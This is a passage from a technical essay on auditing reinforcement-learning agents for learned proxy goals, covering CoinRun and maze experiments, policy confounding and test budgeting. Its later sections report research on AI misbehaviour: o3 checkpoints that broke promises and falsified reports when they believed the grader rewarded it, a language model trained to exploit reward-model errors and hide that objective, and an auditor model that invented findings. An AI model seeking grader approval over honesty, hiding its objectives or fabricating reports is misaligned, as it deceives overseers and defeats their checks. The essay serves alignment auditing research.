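An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Suppose it gets the coin 55% of the time, about as often as the random baseline in the ACE experiment, while an agent that wants the coin gets it 90% of the time. Playing one level with a moved coin then provides only 0.09 bits instead of 0.88. Langosco and colleagues give the rule for updating the probability of a goal R after seeing a run τ:

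P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R).

If the agent misses the coin in one level, the combined probability of "coin" and "yellow" falls from 30% to about 9%. If it gets the coin, the probability rises only to 41%. A batch of 50 levels would almost always distinguish the two kinds of agent, which would collect about 45 and 28 coins. When comparing the resources that tests require, the auditor should therefore count the whole batch as one test.

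Mixed goals are harder to identify. The maze agent that went for the cheese only when the cheese was close would have looked like a cheese-seeker in some tests and a corner-seeker in others. Giving some probability to "none of these" from the start helps, as does varying distances and surroundings within each batch of tests. If the results fit no candidate, finding new candidates is more useful than running more tests.

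### When some mistakes are worse than others

Information gain treats all errors alike. If one goal would do much more harm than the others, a less informative test can be more valuable.

Suppose that in the same example, deploying an agent that ignores the coin does 5 units of harm, and deploying one that chases yellow objects does 200 because the deployed levels contain yellow hazards. Retraining costs 10 units and removes any proxy. Without a test, the auditor would retrain, because deploying the agent would do 0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 23.5 units of harm on average.

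If the auditor recolors the coin first, they have a 10% chance of finding a yellow-seeker and retraining it. Otherwise the agent is safe enough to deploy. The expected cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5, a saving of 5.5. If the auditor moves the coin instead, they have a 30% chance of learning that the agent goes for either the coin or anything yellow. One in three such agents is a yellow-seeker, so the auditor has to retrain. The expected cost is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, a saving of 3.5. Recoloring now comes first, even though it provides about half as much information.

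The third test also saves 3.5, but it costs three times as much as moving the coin. Its extra information distinguishes "right" from "wall", but the auditor would deploy the agent in either case.

When there are too many candidates for a full calculation, a simple score will do for a first ranking:

priority = probability of being learned × harm if learned / cost of testing.

### Moving right or moving to the wall

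Langosco and colleagues made levels with an end wall that their CoinRun agent could pass through, to test whether it was pursuing the wall or the rightward direction. They reasoned that an agent pursuing the wall would stop there or come back to it. The agent kept going right every time it reached the wall (n = 114).

The score of 114 out of 114 is good evidence for "move right", but less decisive than it looks. In training, the episode ended when the agent got the coin beside the wall, so it never had to stay there. An agent that had learned only to reach the wall might also have kept running afterward. A level with a wall to the agent's left and open ground to its right would be a more direct test.

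Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect to guide the actor's training. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. In a typical level with a passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going.

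The critic's estimates are a good source of candidates, but only the actor's behavior can confirm them. Reading the estimates takes much less work than building new levels, but relying on them here would have led the auditor to rank "move to the wall" above "move right". Langosco and colleagues note that the reverse could also happen, with an actor pursuing a proxy even though its critic has learned the intended goal.

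### Spending a small budget first

When there are many candidates, it can make sense to test each one a little before deciding which to test further. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a related problem. When developers change a system built on a language model, it may get worse at some tasks even if its average score improves, and rerunning every test is expensive. CASPER ranks groups of tests by how likely the change is to have worsened the system's performance on them.

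The experiments used a programming agent and 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. CASPER first groups the problems into slices of 5 to 19, using records of whether the original agent succeeded and ten measures of its behavior, such as the share of its turns spent testing and how much it concentrated on a single file. The changed agent then attempts one to four problems from each slice. A classifier uses the change in failure rate to predict whether performance on the whole slice has worsened, improved or stayed the same. CASPER puts the slices where performance seems to have worsened first and orders them by how much the agent's behavior changed.

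Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on two changes of model and two changes of prompt. They plotted the share of worsened slices a developer would find by checking the top 10%, 20% and so on of the ranking, and used the area under that curve as the score. CASPER beat a random order in all 16 combinations of change and sample size, by 7.7% to 49.5%. For one change of model, it scored 0.48 with one problem per slice and 0.61 with four, compared with 0.45 for a random order.

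However, the best scores came from running many tests, since four problems from each of the 52 slices already amount to 208 of the 500. Muse and colleagues also tried 12 versions of the ranking method and reported the best one for each change. For the change between two models from the same family, the worst version scored 0.37 with three problems per slice, below the 0.41 for a random order. They found no existing method to compare with, so a random order was their only baseline, and they tested only one kind of task.

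An auditor with 50 candidates could run the agent on a few distinguishing levels for each one, then use the remaining runs on the candidates where its behavior departed most from the intended goal. CASPER does something similar, but it looks for behavior that has become worse rather than for proxy goals, and it can compare the agent with an earlier version. The auditor would have to compare the agent's behavior with what the intended goal predicts. CASPER's results still suggest that a few runs per candidate are better than none. It generally did better when the change between versions had a larger effect on the agent's behavior, so a proxy that shows up only occasionally would probably be harder to rank.

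### When to stop testing

Further testing has no value when no result would change the auditor's decision. In the example with yellow hazards, suppose recoloring the coin shows the agent isn't a yellow-seeker. The agent could then do at most 5 units of harm, and retraining costs 10, so the auditor would deploy it whatever further tests showed.

The auditor can apply the 3/n bound from the analysis of training samples to a single test. If the agent shows no sign of following the proxy in 300 independent distinguishing levels, we can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1% of such levels. The bound applies only to the kinds of level tested. If an error would be catastrophic, 1% may be far too high, and the auditor should continue testing or look for another safeguard.

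If the budget runs out while serious candidates remain untested, the auditor should record them with their estimated probabilities and harms, so that whoever deploys the agent doesn't assume the tests ruled them out.

### When retraining is cheaper

Sometimes it costs less to change the training data than to find out whether the agent has learned a proxy. Let c be the cost of the test, R the cost of retraining and p the probability that the agent has the proxy. Retraining immediately costs R. Testing first costs c + pR, because the auditor retrains only if the test finds the proxy. Testing first is therefore cheaper when

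c < (1 − p)R.

If retraining takes 30 hours, as each training run did for Langosco and colleagues, a test at p = 0.7 is worth running only if it uses less than the equivalent of 9 hours of retraining. If p = 0.1, the limit is 27 hours. A very likely proxy may therefore not be worth testing when retraining is quick. The auditor should also check the retrained agent, which requires the same levels as the test, so c should include only what it takes to run them on the current agent.

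Changing the training data is most attractive when one change addresses several candidates. In CoinRun, for example, placing coins randomly discourages the agent from learning either "move right" or "move to the wall". Regret-based training doesn't require designers to identify the proxy.

Retraining can also be the wrong choice. For a large language model, R may be so high that almost any test is cheaper. Retraining also backfires if the reward is unreliable in the new situations or if the new data introduce a new confound, as they did for Bharadwaj and colleagues. Continuing to train the existing agent may leave its earlier goals partly in place. Training a new agent from scratch avoids this but costs more.

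All of this assumes that the designers can train on levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this too. The assumption is reasonable for a simulator but less so for situations that arise only in deployment. For those cases, they point to research on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do. Each question takes some of the expert's time, but the designers don't need to know beforehand which proxy the agent has learned.

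## Which proxies do these audits miss?

If no audit suggests a proxy, the auditor can't estimate its probability or harm, rank it against other candidates, or test it. Nearly all the methods described so far look for a describable feature of the input that correlates with reward in one environment. They can therefore miss features that nobody can describe, habits of acting, correlations that the agent's own behavior creates, and goals that fit every environment.

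### Features the auditor has no word for

These audits tend to miss features that have no common name, which a network can still learn to use. In the maze with the yellow line, the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained had most likely learned to find the goal through one color channel of the image. An auditor would log "yellow" and "diagonal line", but few would think to log "bright in the green channel", which covers yellow, green and white things but not red ones.

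These audits can also miss proxies that depend on a combination of features. Forty features make 780 pairs but 9,880 groups of three. In the invented mazes where cheese tended to be on the left with brick walls and on the right with hedges, comparing pairs of features was enough to find the pattern. If the pattern were reversed in large mazes, and half the mazes were large, comparing pairs would miss it because every pairwise correlation would be zero.

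Sparse autoencoders and language models can suggest features that nobody listed. But an autoencoder can't find a feature that its input vectors don't capture, and a language model then has to describe each feature in words that people already use.

The auditor can at least check whether the list is missing a feature, by using the listed features to predict the agent's choices on levels where those features vary independently. The three distances that Mini and colleagues selected predicted the maze agent's choice 82.4% of the time. Some of the remaining choices may be due to chance, which the auditor can test by running the agent several times on each level. If the agent keeps making the same choice on a level and the listed features don't predict it, the list is probably incomplete. This check doesn't identify the missing feature, and it doesn't work if that feature never varies in the test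 levels.

### Proxies in the agent's actions

"Move right" describes what the agent does, so it may not correspond to anything on the screen, and most of the audits can't record it. A table of states has a column for the agent's position but usually none for the button it pressed. Models that predict reward from single frames can differ in whether they rely on the coin or the end wall, but none can learn "keep pressing right", because a frame doesn't contain the agent's actions.

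Saliency maps don't help much either, because a habit of pressing right may not depend on any pixels. A CoinRun agent has to see the saws to jump over them, so its maps highlight obstacles and look sensible. Clustering the agent's errors doesn't reveal the habit in the original levels, because pressing right causes no errors there.

Logging actions as well as states would fix this. An auditor could start the agent in the middle of an ordinary CoinRun level, with the coin sometimes ahead of it and sometimes behind. If the agent presses right in 90% of steps when the coin is ahead and 89% when the coin is behind, the coin's position hardly affects which way the agent moves. Starting in the middle is better than mirroring the level, because the agent has never seen a mirrored level and might fail there only because it is unfamiliar.

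The auditor can also build a copy of the agent that can't see the screen and presses buttons at random, each as often as the agent does. If the copy earns nearly as much reward as the agent, a habit of pressing certain buttons is enough to do well in those levels. If it earns much less, the agent may still have such a habit and use its vision only to avoid obstacles.

Counting button presses works less well in mazes. An agent that pressed only "up" and "right" would get stuck at the first dead end, so an agent heading for the top right corner has to use all four directions. The auditor would need to log where the agent goes over many steps, which again means deciding in advance what to measure.

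### Correlations the agent creates itself

An agent's actions can also make an uninformative feature informative. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same color at the far end. The agent can remember the signal. It earns 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step.

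A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows that path to the matching goal. After the first step, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and go to the goal at the end of its path. This strategy is optimal as long as nothing pushes the agent off the path.

Let X₀ be the signal and L the agent's location partway along. If the two signals are equally common, the information that the location provides about the signal is

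I(X₀; L) = 0 bits when the agent moves at random,
I(X₀; L) = 1 bit when it follows the optimal policy.

The environment's rules are the same in both cases. An auditor who samples states with a random policy would therefore conclude that location doesn't reveal the correct goal. In the trained agent's own play, however, the signal gives no further information about reward once the location is known.

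Suau and colleagues define this in terms of what an agent needs to remember. A summary of the agent's history is "Markov" if it is enough to predict the reward and the next summary in every state, and "π-Markov" if it is enough in the states that policy π visits. In this maze, a Markov summary needs both the signal and the location, but the location alone is enough under the optimal policy after the first step. They prove that a π-Markov summary never needs more variables than a Markov summary, and sometimes needs fewer. A network that learns to ignore unnecessary inputs may therefore drop a variable that it would need in states the policy doesn't visit.

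To test this, they trained agents in the ordinary maze and then added a patch of ice that made the agents slip from one path to the other, after which they earned less reward. Unfamiliar states can't explain the drop, because the states the agents reached after slipping were also possible in the original maze. But a drop in reward doesn't show whether the agents went to the wrong goal or wandered aimlessly.

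Suau and colleagues cite studies that found similar habits in other settings, where agents chose actions based on a timer, their own posture or the actions they had just taken. In a game that always unfolds the same way, an agent can use any of these to work out how far it has got.

An audit of the generator before training can't find correlations that appear only as the agent's play narrows. To find these, the auditor can log play by a random policy, an early copy of the agent and the finished agent, then look for features that become much more informative about reward. The auditor can then push the agent off its usual path, for example by letting another policy take over for a few moves. The agent must still have the information it needs. If the auditor placed it halfway through the maze without showing it the signal, no policy could do better than guessing.

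Preventing the habit is harder than testing for it. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete answer, though some existing methods may help. *Breaking Habits* (2025) examines the role of the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The advantage can be interpreted as the causal effect of an action on the return, which might help an agent ignore features that merely accompany reward. But the agents in the icy maze learned with PPO, which normally uses estimates of the advantage already, so this is at best a partial remedy.

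### Goals that fit every environment

An agent may also learn to pursue reward itself, or the approval of the grader, the process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes a model that has only learned behaviors that earned reward.

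Auditing environments one at a time would miss the goal "do what the grader rewards". An audit of CoinRun might suggest "go right", and an audit of a programming task might suggest "write code that passes only the visible tests". Doing what the grader rewards means getting the coin in CoinRun and passing the tests in the programming task, so no single feature represents this goal in both. If an auditor did add a column for it, that column would be identical to the reward column, so it would look like the thing to be explained rather than a candidate proxy.

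The definition of a distinguishing level leads to the same conclusion. For this proxy, Ṽ is the expected reward, which equals V wherever the reward matches the intended goal. Such levels are all non-distinguishing, so α is zero however much they vary. Moving the coin gives the agent a reason to drop "go right" but not to drop reward-seeking, because getting the coin is still rewarded. Reward-seeking and the intended goal differ only in levels where the reward is wrong, and training on those levels favors the reward-seeker.

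More varied training may even make this goal more likely. Suppose 10,000 training updates are spread evenly across the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by about 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but by only about 10 updates if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced by all 10,000 updates in either case, provided that what the agent learns in one environment carries over to the others.

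A toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this argument. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. These measurements could help test arguments like this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

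The argument doesn't show that a particular model will become a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such motivations are far from certain to arise, and that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well. For example, a model might seek the grader's approval to avoid being modified while caring about something else. An auditor should therefore add these goals to the list by hand, regardless of the environment audits' results.

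### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Testing for reward-seeking requires a case where the grader would reward something other than what the developers want. Describing such a conflict in a prompt doesn't work well, because a model may recognize the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

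They changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one Python style and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(users prefer it),

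where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both preferences because, in early trials, models that read about only one authority's preference assumed that others shared it.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. Changes in Δ are therefore easier to interpret than a single value.

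They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that they were simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

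The method also works for behavior that matters more than coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
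| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A test that happened to reward honesty would have made the checkpoint look trustworthy. The gap also grew on a second task, which involved falsifying reports.

These results are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, but they don't test the prediction about variety, because the checkpoints differ in how long they trained. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

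The method also takes a lot of compute. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 models for each o3 checkpoint to compare coding styles. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, since both follow the grader while it monitors them. Finding a reward-seeker also doesn't provide a way to fix it, because penalizing the bad behavior may only teach the model that the grader now rewards something else.

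### A blind test with a planted objective

Normally, nobody knows what an audit has missed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a language model an objective they knew in advance. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model began exploiting the other five as well, which is good evidence that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general. They also trained it to hide this objective.

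Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. A team succeeded if it explained that the model was exploiting reward-model errors and identified more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | How the team found the key documents | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Prompts and sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
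| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoder | Prompts and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up roughly 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample (0.01%). Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features became active. One of these features responded to text about reward-model errors, and the researcher used it to find the documents directly.

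Team 3 could have examined the model's internals but only prompted it, as Team 4 did. Access to the training data therefore probably explains their different results, although the teams also varied in size and background. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the data by meaning could surface the same documents for some queries, but an auditor generally still had to know roughly what to look for.

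An audit of features that track reward might have listed chocolate in recipes and many of the other rewarded habits as separate candidates. It would have had no examples of the five errors that the model learned to exploit without practice, and the separate entries would not have revealed the common objective. Team 4 noticed various odd behaviors but couldn't rule out that the model had learned each one directly.

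The exercise shows that auditors can find a hidden objective when a few training documents explain it. They might do much worse if the objective emerged gradually from rewards, as reward-seeking seems to have done in o3, because no such documents would exist. However, the researchers trained the model to hide its objective, which may have made the task harder than a real audit.

Three successes are also weak evidence of how often audits succeed. Even if we treat them as independent, a success rate as low as 37% would produce three in a row 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). All three teams investigated the same model, so the result is even weaker evidence about other objectives. No team received a model without a planted objective, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms.

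Repeating the test with many models, including harmless ones, would help. Rosu and Wang (2026) did something similar in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a language model to investigate other models with planted behaviors. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. They also cite the AuditBench benchmark, on which auditing systems already in use largely failed against models hardened to resist investigation. Even a large set of such tests covers only the behaviors researchers think to plant.
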